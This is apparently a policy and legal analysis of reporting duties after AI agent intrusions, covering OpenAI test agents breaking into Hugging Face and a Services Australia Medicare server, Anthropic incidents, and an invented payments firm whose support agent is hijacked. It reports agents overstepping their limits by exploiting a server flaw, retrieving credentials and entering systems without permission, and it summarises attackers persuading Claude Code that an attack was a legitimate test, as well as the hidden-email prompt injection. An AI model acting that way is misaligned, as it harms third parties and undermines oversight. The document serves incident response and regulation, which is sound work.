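The suit asks the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). A judge who agreed could impose containment measures that neither California's frontier law nor any voluntary standard required in July. If the case survives the early stages, LASST could also demand internal documents about the missed warnings. But the suit was filed eleven weeks after the intrusion, too late to help Hugging Face respond to it.

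### What voluntary practice achieved

No voluntary standard required OpenAI to tell anyone about the intrusion either. NIST did not publish its practices for escaped agents, which would class the intrusion as a control incident, until October.

OpenAI followed those practices much more closely after 20 July than before. It contacted Hugging Face at once, told the public the next day, reported the software flaws to the vendor and brought in outside reviewers. Earlier, it had relied on a package service as a barrier and had resumed testing soon after agents broke through it. The practices tell developers to expect that kind of failure.

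Security professionals also produced advice faster than any regulator. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which hundreds of security chiefs reviewed, came out on 27 July, six days after OpenAI accepted responsibility. Other companies could start checking their own agents while OpenAI was still investigating.

The voluntary response worked because both companies wanted to cooperate. Hugging Face gained by warning its users, and OpenAI knew that Hugging Face already had a detailed log of the attack. A company that found the same evidence of an attack nobody else had noticed would find it much harder to decide whether to disclose it. Apart from Article 55, no standard or law considered here would clearly have required it to do so.

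Hugging Face, as the victim, had clearer duties than OpenAI. If the agents had exposed personal data, the GDPR or American breach laws might have required Hugging Face to notify authorities or the people affected. In its first statement, the company promised to contact affected parties "as required", while it was still working out whether there were any. It therefore had to consider several notification deadlines before it knew who had caused the intrusion.

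### Anthropic's three organisations

Anthropic disclosed in the same summer that its Claude model had reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In the OpenAI case, by contrast, Hugging Face announced the intrusion into its systems before OpenAI knew of its own involvement.

The same legal objection applies to Anthropic, since its Claude model was also being tested, but the answer could differ. If Anthropic was already selling the model, it would find the exemption for research before release harder to use. The Commission has to examine each model's release status, even though the two incidents look alike to the victims.

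### A campaign with people behind it

The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 posed a different problem. Attackers used Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases. The agent did most of the work, but people chose the targets and approved the important steps. The attackers had persuaded the model that it was doing legitimate security testing.

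In this case, Anthropic could connect the attacks to accounts on its own service, so it did not need a victim to tell it which model was involved. It banned the accounts, notified the affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Identifying the people behind the accounts was harder because they had good reason to hide. Anthropic concluded with high confidence that they were a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002.

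Anthropic kept most of the evidence for that conclusion private. Some security researchers complained that it had published no technical traces, such as network addresses, that they could use to check the claim or search their own systems. Companies have good reason to withhold such material, since it can teach attackers how to avoid detection. But a government that wants to protest to another government or impose sanctions needs evidence beyond a company's confidence in its own conclusion.

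Attackers can also split the evidence of an operation between AI vendors by using more than one. ai-era's *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach (Gambit Security, Feb 2026)* describes a single operator who used two AI platforms against nine Mexican government targets over about seven weeks. Each vendor would have seen only its own part of the operation. Gambit Security uncovered the campaign by recovering the operator's materials. The account does not tie the operator to any state.

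In the Hugging Face case, identifying OpenAI as the operator nearly finished the investigation, because there was no hidden person or government to find. Hugging Face could also check OpenAI's explanation against its own logs. Most of Anthropic's readers had no comparable evidence to check the claim about China.

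## The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI searched the records of its earlier tests for other organisations that its agents had affected. By mid-August it had found an earlier break-in, on a server belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It told the agency on 10 September, almost twelve weeks after the break-in. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls this the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. That excludes attacks directed by a person, such as the one on Mexican government agencies.

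### A question about skin medicines

OpenAI trains its models to do research by giving them detailed questions to answer from published statistics. In June it asked an experimental model how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. OpenAI never meant to release this model and ran it without the full safeguards of its public products. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces the company's account.

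Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament, reports that the agent, searching for the spending figure, first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June it turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a Services Australia website that publishes totals. The agent discovered that the server would run commands sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It used this flaw to search source code and system settings for the figure.

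Nobody had hijacked the agent or asked it to break in. OpenAI's later review found that its models had also visited three other public bodies:

| Body | What OpenAI says its models did |
|---|---|
| Services Australia | Ran commands, wrote files, and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics |
| New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research | Queried a public crime map, which returned configuration data, logs and website metadata |
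| Victorian Department of Health | Used an exposed access key to retrieve a reporting configuration and aggregate survey statistics |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Retrieved statistics that appear to have been public, and failed to get past access controls |

Only the first of these is clearly a break-in. The crime map sends credentials to every visitor's browser, and OpenAI says it is unclear how much of the Victorian material should have been publicly accessible. The company found no access to anyone's medical or crime records at any of the four.

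### An email to a tip-off inbox

OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August. The company emailed Services Australia at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, using an address where the public can report security flaws. It said there was a "security vulnerability", briefly explained what the model had done and offered a briefing with evidence. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), Guardian Australia later reported that OpenAI had used AI to help write the email.

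Services Australia's staff missed the email that day and found it on the afternoon of Friday 11 September, during a daily review of the inbox. They began checking the flaw on Monday and confirmed it on Tuesday with help from penetration testers, who attack systems to find weaknesses. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the Australian AI Safety Institute did not hear of the breach until nine days after OpenAI's email.

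The delays add up to about three months. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice what its agent had done and at least another 29 to tell the agency. The government's nine-day delay was much shorter, but it would have been harmful if the agent had still been active or had taken patients' records.

*Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident*, by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), explains the government's part of the delay. Agencies had well-tested procedures for malicious attacks, but these were not designed to identify and handle this new kind of incident. Officials were unsure how novel it was, so they did not consider its wider consequences early. The wording of the email probably made this worse. Security teams receive many messages about website flaws, so a technician has little reason to alert the Prime Minister's office to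 a message headed as another one.

The email also now appears to contain a serious mistake. It said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but the company's statement in late September listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. An agency needs to know at once about any access to credentials, because it has to replace every password or key an intruder may hold. First reports are often wrong, which is why the European and Chinese rules require follow-up reports, but no Australian rule required OpenAI to send a correction.

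Australians learned of the breach about two weeks after the email, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it. In the tabled messages, government staff worried that OpenAI would disclose it before they were ready. 2GB's *'Why now?'* (2026) reports that the opposition's Andrew Hastie accused the government of lacking transparency.

### What Australian law required

No Australian law required a developer to report what its agent had done to somebody else's computer. The government had considered ten mandatory guardrails for AI but dropped them in 2025, according to Region (2026). Its policy was to keep existing laws as the foundation for dealing with AI risks, as the Australian Government told a Senate committee. Those laws put the duty to report mainly on the organisation that suffers an incident:

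| Law | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy Act | The organisation holding the personal information | A breach likely to cause serious harm | As soon as practicable, after up to 30 days to assess a suspected breach |
| Security of Critical Infrastructure Act | The operator of the infrastructure | An incident that affects the infrastructure | 12 hours if the impact is significant, otherwise 72 hours |
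| Cyber Security Act | A business that pays a ransom or has one paid for it | The payment | 72 hours |

OpenAI fitted none of these descriptions. Services Australia probably had nothing to report under the Privacy Act either, since nobody has found that the agent reached personal information. The agency did have duties under the Protective Security Policy Framework, the government's security rules for its own agencies, under which they are expected to report cyber incidents to the Australian Signals Directorate. But Services Australia apparently didn't know about the breach until it read OpenAI's email, so it could not have reported it earlier.

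An agency that neglects the framework faces criticism from auditors rather than a fine. The national auditor, ANAO, had already found in *Management of cyber security incidents* that Services Australia was poorly placed to keep its services running, or restore them, after a significant cyber incident. The agency agreed to all ten recommendations addressed to it.

Criminal law offered little more. The federal Criminal Code prohibits unauthorised access to restricted data and can apply to conduct abroad that has its result on an Australian computer. Proving fault was therefore a bigger obstacle than OpenAI's location in California. The prosecution would have to prove that someone intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. A court can attribute this intent and knowledge to a company that authorised or tolerated an offence, but this is difficult when no employee chose the target or knew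 about the intrusion. The lawsuit against OpenAI in San Francisco faces much the same problem with the word "knowingly". The prohibition on unauthorised access also does not require an intruder to report the intrusion.

*Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, by the Australian law firm Sparke Helmore, suggests other legal options, including a civil claim for serious invasion of privacy. Such a claim would have no basis here without personal information.

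OpenAI could delay reporting the breach because nobody else knew what had happened and it faced no deadline, even under California's SB 53, since nobody was injured. An Australian developer would have had the same freedom, so the lack of a duty to report mattered more than OpenAI's location overseas. Its location would matter later if an Australian regulator wanted to check the company's account against logs stored in the United States.

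Although the agent had stopped, the delay left a government server open to anyone else who found the flaw. OpenAI knew from mid-August that outsiders could run commands on the server, but Services Australia did not start fixing it until September.

### What the government has decided

The *Terms of Reference* for PM&C's review, published on 24 September, covered reporting requirements, information-sharing within government, the obligations of AI firms, the adequacy of existing offences and the security of agencies' own systems. The government released 18 recommendations on 10 November, less than seven weeks later, and accepted them all. It initially withheld the full review, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons.

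Services Australia helped with the review, so it took part in judging its own response. The Cyber Security Act provides for an independent board to review serious or novel cyber incidents, and that board would have been a better choice to assess the agency's response. The departmental review had the advantage of producing recommendations in less than seven weeks.

Accepting the recommendations committed the government to less than it may seem, because several only ask officials to consider or explore something. On the same day, ministers announced plans that go further:

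| Measure | Position after 10 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety incidents (recommendation 3) | Accepted as something to "consider"; ministers also plan a duty to notify "rapidly", with no deadline in hours or days yet |
| Protection for those who report incidents and near misses (4) | Officials will explore options |
| New criminal penalties, including a "failure to prevent" offence (8) | The Attorney-General's Department will consider options with the police and other agencies |
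| An AI safety regulator that can impose significant penalties | Announced, but not yet set up |
| Independent assessment of models by the AI Safety Institute | Announced, but not yet in force |
| Legislation containing the mandatory protections | Planned for 2027 |

A developer whose agent enters an Australian server today still has no more duty to report it than OpenAI had in June.

Bot Mutiny lists six duties that the government is considering for AI companies. Several, such as publishing a safety framework and allowing independent evaluation, resemble European or Californian rules. One could go further than the EU's AI Act by requiring security controls at all stages of a model's development and deployment. A bill with that wording would leave much less room for the dispute over research that the European Commission faces.

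Recommendation 4 would extend an idea that Australia already uses for cyber incidents. Under its "limited use" rules, a company can tell the Australian Signals Directorate or the Coordinator about an attack, and they may use the information to respond but generally not to build a regulatory case against the company. The rules do not give immunity, since a regulator can still gather the same facts in other ways. With similar protection, OpenAI could have called the Coordinator on 12 August without first working out how a regulator might use what it said.

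The review also recommends exploring staff exchanges with developers and encouraging leading firms to do research and safety work in Australia, partly to increase the government's leverage over them. OpenAI has promised funding for cyber defences and a local response task force. The government would find it easier to enforce an order against a firm with offices and staff in Australia, but it may be slower to fine a firm it had encouraged to come.

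### A "failure to prevent" offence

Recommendation 8 includes two options for criminal law. One is to attach criminal penalties to the worst breaches of future AI regulation. The other is to create an offence for a company that develops an AI model which "engages in harmful conduct", if the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the cyber security minister, Tony Burke, defended the idea by saying nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

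Australia already has an offence of this kind. Since September 2024, a company has been criminally liable if an employee or agent bribes a foreign official for its benefit, unless the company proves that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Prosecutors do not need to show that a director knew about the bribe. If the same approach applied to AI, a court would examine OpenAI's precautions and would not need to decide who at the company knew what the agent was doing.

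In the Medicare case, a prosecutor might point out that OpenAI gave an experimental model live internet access without its usual safeguards, and that the company has since blocked such access. OpenAI could reply that it had set a harmless research task and expected the model to use published figures. It could add that improving a safeguard after an accident does not prove that the old one was unreasonable. A court could use a voluntary document such as NIST's October practices to help decide which steps were reasonable, as it could in a negligence suit.

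The proposal has gaps that drafters would need to fill. It doesn't define harmful conduct, and reading program files on a statistics server may not qualify. It also covers only the company that develops the model. If a travel firm gives an agent it bought far too much access and the agent breaks into an airline's system, the offence as described would apply to the developer, even though the travel firm may have been the careless one.

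The offence would not speed up reporting by itself, either. A company that fears prosecution has a reason to let its lawyers study an incident before anyone tells the victim. Parliament could counter this by protecting prompt reports and punishing late ones, but it would have to design the third, fourth and eighth recommendations together.

The Guardian reported that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the June breach. Albanese did not answer directly when reporters asked whether the company had avoided charges because it had not broken the law.

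### Was the harm too small for new powers?

Albanese called the direct consequences minor. The agent took aggregate statistics and technical files from a site for publishing statistics, and nobody lost money or medical care. One could argue that a regulator, compulsory model assessments and a new crime are disproportionate to the breach, and that better security on one server would have prevented it. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the review made clear that the country already had really good protections.

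According to the review, the breach matters less for its immediate effects than for what it revealed about Australia's preparedness. That seems right, and the credentials strengthen the point. The government knew how small the harm was largely because the company that owned the agent told it, and the company's first account omitted something important. If the same agent had entered a payments system, Australia would have depended on the same company to notice and on its report reaching the government through the same inbox.

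Objections to the breadth of the powers are stronger. Recommendation 3 mentions "misaligned behaviour", which could include every test in which a model fails to follow an instruction. OpenAI's retrospective review covered billions of runs, so a duty that broad would overwhelm a regulator with reports about events that never left the laboratory. A duty to report only when an agent reaches somebody else's system without permission would have covered the Medicare breach and excluded most of the other events. The government has not yet chosen a threshold, so it can still avoid this problem.

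Others doubt that the plan is strong enough. The AI researcher Toby Walsh wants the people in charge of AI companies to be criminally liable, arguing that the companies are too wealthy for fines to work. It is hard to judge whether fines would work, because the government has not proposed an amount and the EU has not yet tested its own fines on a leading developer. Prins Ralson, who heads the Australian Computer Society, asked where the government would find people able to test advanced models and investigate incidents. Europe's AI Office also has difficulty finding such people.

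### The same gap in other countries

Schwab and colleagues compared twenty jurisdictions, none of which is home to a leading developer, and many of them are in Australia's position. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, the researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and regulators' websites for documents that define general-purpose AI or address its particular risks. They found 101, read them in full, and sorted the relevant provisions into four areas: assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, prohibiting or monitoring dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents.

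When the researchers completed a search and found nothing in an area, they recorded the absence as a finding, and outside experts checked the results for every jurisdiction. A blank in their table is therefore better evidence of absence than a blank in most surveys. However, the twenty jurisdictions are not a random sample, and the study covers what documents require, not whether anyone complies.

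Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no provision of their own on reporting serious incidents involving general-purpose AI: Canada, Chile, France, Germany, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. EU law covers such reporting in France and Germany, so eight have no provision at all. Japan and Kenya have reporting provisions, but neither has any binding law in the four areas. Binding duties that apply to developers before an incident are also rare. Only the EU and South Korea have laws in force that require providers across the economy to assess the risks of their models.

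Australia is not one of the ten. Schwab and colleagues credit it with a reporting provision in a document that covers AI generally, yet OpenAI had no legal duty to report. The provision is probably guidance, since the Rapid Review was still recommending months later that the government consider mandatory reporting. A binding Australian online safety standard from 2024 defines this kind of AI, but it applies to suppliers of internet services, not to a developer testing a model in-house.

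A binding reporting provision might not have helped either. The study counts a reporting duty only if serious harm triggers it, such as a death, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a serious violation of human rights. The Medicare breach probably falls below that level, so OpenAI might not have reported it even in some of the ten jurisdictions with such a provision.

Australian governments have used their authority mainly over the AI they buy or run. New South Wales requires its agencies to ask whether a system would resist being shut down and whether it shows signs of deception or self-preservation. The state's crime statistics bureau had no occasion to ask these questions about OpenAI's agent, because the agent was an outside visitor to its website.

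## What one compromised agent costs a multinational firm in compliance

OpenAI had no legal deadline for telling Australia what its agent had done. By contrast, a company that loses control of an agent on its own systems may have to notify authorities in several countries before it knows what happened. The example below applies real rules to an invented firm and attack.

A licensed payments company in Frankfurt has subsidiaries in New York, Mumbai, Sydney and Shanghai. It bought its customer-support agent from a software vendor, which built the agent on an American developer's model. The agent reads customers' emails, looks up their records and can refund up to €200 without approval. One Saturday night a stranger sends it an email containing hidden instructions. By Monday morning the agent has read 40,000 customer records and issued 300 false refunds averaging €150, a total of €45,000. At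 09:00 a fraud analyst notices that the refunds went to a handful of accounts, and the security team soon confirms the hijacking.

The records contain names, email addresses, bank account numbers and recent payments. They belong to 26,000 customers in the EU, 7,000 in the United States, 4,000 in India, 2,000 in Australia and 1,000 in China. The agent never needed the Chinese records, because staff in Shanghai answer those customers themselves, but nobody had removed its access.

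### From Monday morning to the following month

The security team cancels the agent's credentials and saves a copy of its memory and logs. The firm's shortest fixed deadlines are in India. Since 2022, the national computer emergency response team, CERT-In, has required organisations to report certain incidents, including data breaches and attacks on AI applications, within six hours of noticing them. India's central bank, the RBI, also gives six hours to the non-bank payment operators it authorises, which include the Mumbai subsidiary. Both reports are due at 15:00 in Frankfurt (19:30 in Mumbai). CERT-In accepts whatever facts the firm has by then. Failing to comply with CERT-In's directions can be punished by up to a year in prison or a fine of up to 10 million rupees (roughly $110,000).

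In Germany the firm must decide whether the incident is "major" under DORA, the EU's law on the digital resilience of financial firms. In this case, lost data and affected customers in more than one member state are enough to make it major. If the firm classifies it as major at 13:00, its first report to the financial supervisor, BaFin, is due at 17:00. Deciding later would move the deadline back, but to no later than 09:00 on Tuesday.

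Two more reports are due by 09:00 on Thursday. One goes to the data-protection authority in Hesse, which can act as lead authority for customers across the EU. The other goes to New York's Department of Financial Services, which licenses the American subsidiary. New York requires the subsidiary to report any cybersecurity incident that affects it and that it must also report to another government body.

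| Deadline, Frankfurt time | Recipient | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|
| "Immediately", with no fixed hour | Chinese cyberspace authorities | The leak of personal information |
| Monday 15:00 | CERT-In and the RBI | Noticing the incident |
| Monday 17:00 | BaFin, first report | Classifying the incident as major at 13:00 |
| Thursday 09:00 | Hesse's data-protection authority | Becoming aware of the breach |
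| Thursday 09:00 | New York's Department of Financial Services | Determining that an incident occurred |
| Thursday 17:00 | BaFin, second report | Sending the first report |
| 30 days | US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Discovering that the breach affects at least 500 consumers |
| As soon as practicable, after up to 30 days to assess | Australia's privacy regulator | Suspecting, then confirming, a breach likely to cause serious harm |
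| One month after the second report | BaFin, final report | Sending the second report |

That makes ten reports to eight authorities in five countries. The firm must also notify the customers, since a criminal who knows somebody's bank and recent payments can send a convincing fake message. In the United States, state laws govern how and when it must do so, and some require a separate notice to the state's attorney general.

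In China, the firm's duty to notify comes from the Personal Information Protection Law. The four-hour deadline does not apply, because 1,000 leaked records are far below its threshold of one million.

### The SEC's rule and the unfinished CIRCIA

If the firm's shares trade in New York, it may also have to tell investors about the incident. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires American listed companies to disclose a cyber incident on Form 8-K within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. The deadline runs from that decision rather than from the discovery of the attack, but the company cannot delay the decision unreasonably.

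A German company would usually file as a foreign private issuer on Form 6-K, which has no four-day limit but requires the company to report promptly what it discloses elsewhere about a material incident, for example in an announcement to the Frankfurt exchange. A loss of €45,000 would hardly matter to investors in a large payments group, though a loss of customers might. Lawyers still expected the SEC to scrutinise corporate cybersecurity under its current chairman, according to Bloomberg Government's *Companies Weigh AI Cyber Risks in Disclosures to Atkins' SEC* (2026).

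The other federal rule is not yet in force. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022 and left the details to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Covered organisations will have to report a serious enough incident within 72 hours of having good reason to think it happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that CISA sent the rule to the White House on 1 October 2026 and that the review was still pending on 10 November.

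The proposed version would cover an estimated 316,244 organisations in 16 sectors, according to PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure*. Those sectors include financial services, so the rule might apply to the New York subsidiary. The final rule may be narrower. In *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026) looked for hints of CISA's intentions in its June meetings with industry.

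For now, only federal civilian agencies must report to CISA, but the subsidiary could report voluntarily and ask for protection from public disclosure. CISA's new form, published on 9 November, includes questions about whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider threat. A hijacked agent doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories, because the attacker manipulated software instead of a person and the software then used its own valid credentials.

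### The AI laws that do not apply

No AI statute requires any of the ten reports. Under the EU's AI Act, the firm is a deployer, and answering customers' questions is not a high-risk use, so neither the firm nor the vendor has to report a serious incident under Article 73. If the firm had built the agent itself, it would be the provider, but the system would still not be high-risk. The reporting duty could apply from December 2027 if the agent also assessed people's creditworthiness, which the Act lists as a high-risk use.

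The AI Act's duties for the most powerful models fall on the American developer, which might have to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model. The developer may never learn of this breach unless the firm or the vendor tells it. California's SB 53 also applies only to developers, as New York's RAISE Act will from January, and nobody was injured in this incident. China's filing rules cover generative AI services offered to the public in China, and this agent does not answer Chinese customers.

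The agent is generally not a product under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, because the firm's customers reach it by email and through the website. But if the agent is also built into the firm's phone app, the firm could count as the app's manufacturer and owe an early warning by 09:00 on Tuesday.

The firm would owe nearly the same reports if a thief had used an employee's stolen password, so its existing procedures mostly work. But an authority that receives a report about stolen records may not learn that an agent read them, let alone which model the agent used, unless the firm volunteers it.

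### When the duties conflict

Most of these duties add work but don't conflict, so a firm with enough staff can meet a six-hour deadline and a 72-hour deadline in the same week. Duties are harder to manage when complying with one rule makes it harder to comply with another, and logs are the main example.

To answer the regulators' questions, the Frankfurt team must know which records the agent opened and whether it sent them anywhere. A complete log of its searches and messages would show this, but it would also contain a second copy of the names and bank details in the stolen records, which an attacker could steal too. The GDPR requires the firm to secure personal data, which in practice involves some monitoring, but also to collect no more than it needs and delete it once it is no longer needed.

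The logs a firm needs to detect a compromised agent can also capture personal data that privacy law restricts. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research centre generally sceptical of heavy regulation, calls this the "Telemetry Paradox" in its comments to NIST on agent security. In one of ICLE's two examples, a hospital uses an agent to help process insurance claims. To detect prompt injection and unusual bills, the hospital needs logs of the agent's tool calls and reasoning, but these can capture patients' health information. American health-privacy law limits the use of that information to the minimum necessary, and the GDPR may add stricter limits if some of the patients are European.

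The second example is a software company whose agent works inside many customers' systems. The company must compare the agent's behaviour across sessions to notice whether it is gaining privileges or moving from one system to another. Each customer's contract may set different rules for how long the same stream of logs must be kept, who may see it and when it must be deleted.

The payments firm has both problems, and a third in India. CERT-In requires organisations to keep logs for 180 days and produce them on request, and from May 2027 India's data-protection rules will require them to keep certain logs for a year. The RBI requires payment data to be stored only in India, with limited exceptions for cross-border transactions and for processing abroad. If the agent's log in Frankfurt copies the payment details of 4,000 Indian customers, keeping that log may break the storage rule, even though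 the firm needs it to explain the breach.

American regulators can also object both to how a firm uses surveillance technology and to how much data it collects and keeps. ICLE cites two FTC cases. The case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid established that a firm can break the law by using AI surveillance technology without reasonable safeguards. In the other, the FTC ordered the alcohol-delivery company Drizly to minimise the data it collected and delete what it no longer needed.

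ICLE argues that firms respond to this uncertainty by logging too little, and supports the argument with the Gordon–Loeb model of security spending. In that model, a firm should never spend more than 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the expected loss from a weakness on fixing it. If the payments firm expected to lose €1 million a year through its agent, it should spend at most about €370,000. Lawyers' fees and special storage make each euro of monitoring less effective, so the firm buys less of it. The 37% limit depends on assumptions about how quickly spending reduces risk, and later researchers constructed cases in which it fails.

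The argument is plausible, but ICLE does not measure how much logging firms have given up because of privacy law, and its evidence is weak. It cites, for example, a €32 million fine, later reduced by a court, that France's data-protection authority imposed on an Amazon warehouse company. That case was mainly about timing how fast employees worked, which is very different from recording an agent's tool calls. The GDPR recognises network security as a legitimate reason to process personal data. The EU's data-protection board has also criticised a lack of monitoring, describing breaches in which data left "without leaving a trace in the logs".

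A firm can reduce the conflict by keeping two kinds of log. The first records only the time, the tool, an internal record number and any message's destination. It contains few personal details, so the firm can justify keeping it longer and analysing it in one place. The second holds the full text, stays encrypted in the customer's country and expires sooner. In this case the first log would have shown 40,000 searches and 300 refunds over a weekend, and the malicious email would still be in the inbox. The method works less well against slow memory poisoning, because the text that explains the attack may have expired before anyone looks for it.

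Public disclosure creates another conflict. In May 2025 five American banking associations petitioned the SEC to withdraw its disclosure rule. According to LexBlog, they argued that announcing an incident directly conflicts with confidential reporting to other authorities. The SEC's *Comments on Joint Petition for Rulemaking* shows that the petition also covers the Form 6-K requirement, so it would help foreign companies too. The banks are right to worry about timing, because other companies use the same vendor's agent and an early announcement could lead attackers to try the same trick on them. But the SEC doesn't require technical details that would hinder a company's response, and the US attorney general can approve a delay when disclosure would endanger national security or public safety. Withdrawing the rule would also deprive investors of a warning that companies seldom want to give.

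Very short deadlines also make mistakes more likely. At 15:00 on Monday, the firm might tell CERT-In that it has found no sign that data left its systems. If the logs show otherwise on Wednesday, the firm must correct that report and check what it told BaFin.

### What the cost figures measure

No public study estimates the cost of an incident exactly like this one, but the firm could make a rough estimate. If each of the ten reports took lawyers and engineers 25 hours at €300 an hour, the reports would cost €75,000, more than the attacker stole. The hours and hourly rate are also invented. The example mainly shows that the cost of reporting depends on how many authorities are involved, so a small theft in five countries can cost more to report than a large one at home.

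For IBM's 2025 study of data breaches, the Ponemon Institute studied 600 organisations that had suffered breaches and estimated the average cost at $4.44 million. Notifying regulators, customers and others accounted for about $390,000 of this, or 9%. Detection and lost business each cost more than three times as much. The figures are reconstructed estimates, and IBM has a reason to make breaches look expensive because it sells security products, but it has less reason to distort the share spent on notification.

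Published estimates of the AI Act's cost mostly concern high-risk systems. A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that a provider with no quality-management system would spend €193,000 to €330,000 setting one up. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank with funding from technology companies, used that study to argue that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years. Researchers who worked on the study objected that its highest estimates were for firms starting from nothing, and that most AI systems would not be high-risk. These costs are close to zero for the payments firm's support agent.

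The Commission has also estimated the savings from its November 2025 proposal to simplify digital rules, which covers data protection and cookies as well as incident reports. According to the European Parliament's summary, *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, the Commission expected to save at least €1 billion a year, plus €1 billion once, and put the three-year total at €5 billion or more. The annual and one-off amounts add up to only €4 billion over three years, though "at least" allows for a higher total. The summary does not give a separate figure for incident reporting. The Commission made the proposal without a comprehensive impact assessment (Turki 2026, *Digitaler Omnibus*), so outsiders have little means of checking the estimate.

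The most cited figure for the United States is the Department of Homeland Security's 2023 count of 45 federal cyber-incident reporting requirements in force, administered by 22 agencies, with seven more proposed. Congress ordered the review and the agencies supplied the information, so the count is probably sound, but it doesn't measure the burden on any one firm, because many of the rules apply to a single industry. The overlap is clearer for utilities, where one incident can require reports to several federal agencies with different deadlines and definitions. A panel held by Congress's audit office heard this complaint again this year, according to Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization*.

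Surveys mainly record managers' opinions of the rules. In a January 2025 report, the World Economic Forum said that 76% of the security chiefs it polled at its own conference thought fragmented regulation greatly affected their ability to comply. People at such a conference probably work for large international companies, so the result is weak evidence about small ones. In the same report, 78% of private-sector leaders thought that cyber and privacy regulations reduced risk.

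### Do interested parties exaggerate?

Nearly every cost figure comes from somebody with a stake in it. Trade groups want fewer rules, security companies want larger budgets, and the Commission wants support for its proposal. Regulators, by contrast, are tempted to understate costs. When CISA proposed its rule in 2024, it estimated the cost to industry at about $1.4 billion over 11 years. Divided among 316,244 organisations, that is roughly $400 a year each, enough to pay for only a few hours of a lawyer's time at most. Most of those organisations would never file a report, so even if the average is right, it doesn't show what filing would cost one that does.

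A stronger objection is that estimating the cost of each law separately counts the same work repeatedly. A firm that limits its agent's access, logs its actions and rehearses an incident plan has done much of what DORA, the GDPR and the FTC require. The Cyber Risk Institute, which financial firms founded, has condensed more than 2,500 regulatory provisions into 318 statements that a firm can assess once. The institute has an interest in promoting its own product, but anyone can compare the statements with the rules. If the overlap is anywhere near that large, adding the separate estimates together will greatly exaggerate the total.

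The objection applies more to controls than to reports. One limit on refunds can satisfy five regulators, but each regulator requires its own report, with its own form, deadline and threshold for how serious an incident must be. The total estimated for building secure systems is therefore probably too high, but the reporting burden in the first three days after an incident is real, and it falls on the same few people who are trying to stop the attack.

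### One set of controls, or the strictest rule everywhere

The simplest remedy needs no legislator. A firm lists its controls once and records which rules each of them helps to meet:

| Control | Rules it helps to meet | What still differs |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can open only the record of the customer who wrote to it | DORA, GDPR, FTC safeguards rule, Chinese and Indian security duties | Very little |
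| The firm logs every tool call | DORA, GDPR, CERT-In's directions | Where the log is stored, for how long, and who may read it |
| One incident plan with named contacts | All of them | Triggers, forms and deadlines |

The limit in the first row would have helped the payments firm more than any reform of reporting. The stranger's email could then have exposed only one record instead of 40,000, and most of the ten reports would probably have been unnecessary. A cap on total refunds per hour would have contained the rest of the damage.

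ICLE wants NIST to publish tables that match NIST's frameworks to ISO standards, so that each firm does not have to pay for the analysis. It also cites research that found that security controls only partly overlap with data-protection requirements, with gaps in how long firms keep logs and who can see them. The firm in the example had trouble with both of those questions, so a shared table would save it money but would not solve its hardest problem.

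Some companies prefer to apply the strictest rule everywhere, which works well for deadlines up to a point. A firm that prepares every first report within six hours will meet BaFin's 24-hour limit and New York's 72-hour limit, but it will also send early guesses to authorities that were willing to wait for facts. DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026) makes a related complaint for the technology industry, that Europe's mismatched deadlines force companies to file premature updates.

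No single data rule is the strictest. Keeping every log for a year would comply with Indian law but might breach the GDPR, while deleting logs after a month would do the reverse. Storing all payment data in India would satisfy the RBI but no other regulator. The firm therefore has to follow different rules for different customers and know whose data is in each log.

### Mutual recognition

Under mutual recognition, one authority accepts a report or certificate made for another. The EU already does this internally. The Hesse authority takes the lead on the breach for customers in every member state, so the firm does not have to write to 27 data-protection authorities, which probably saves it more work than any portal could.

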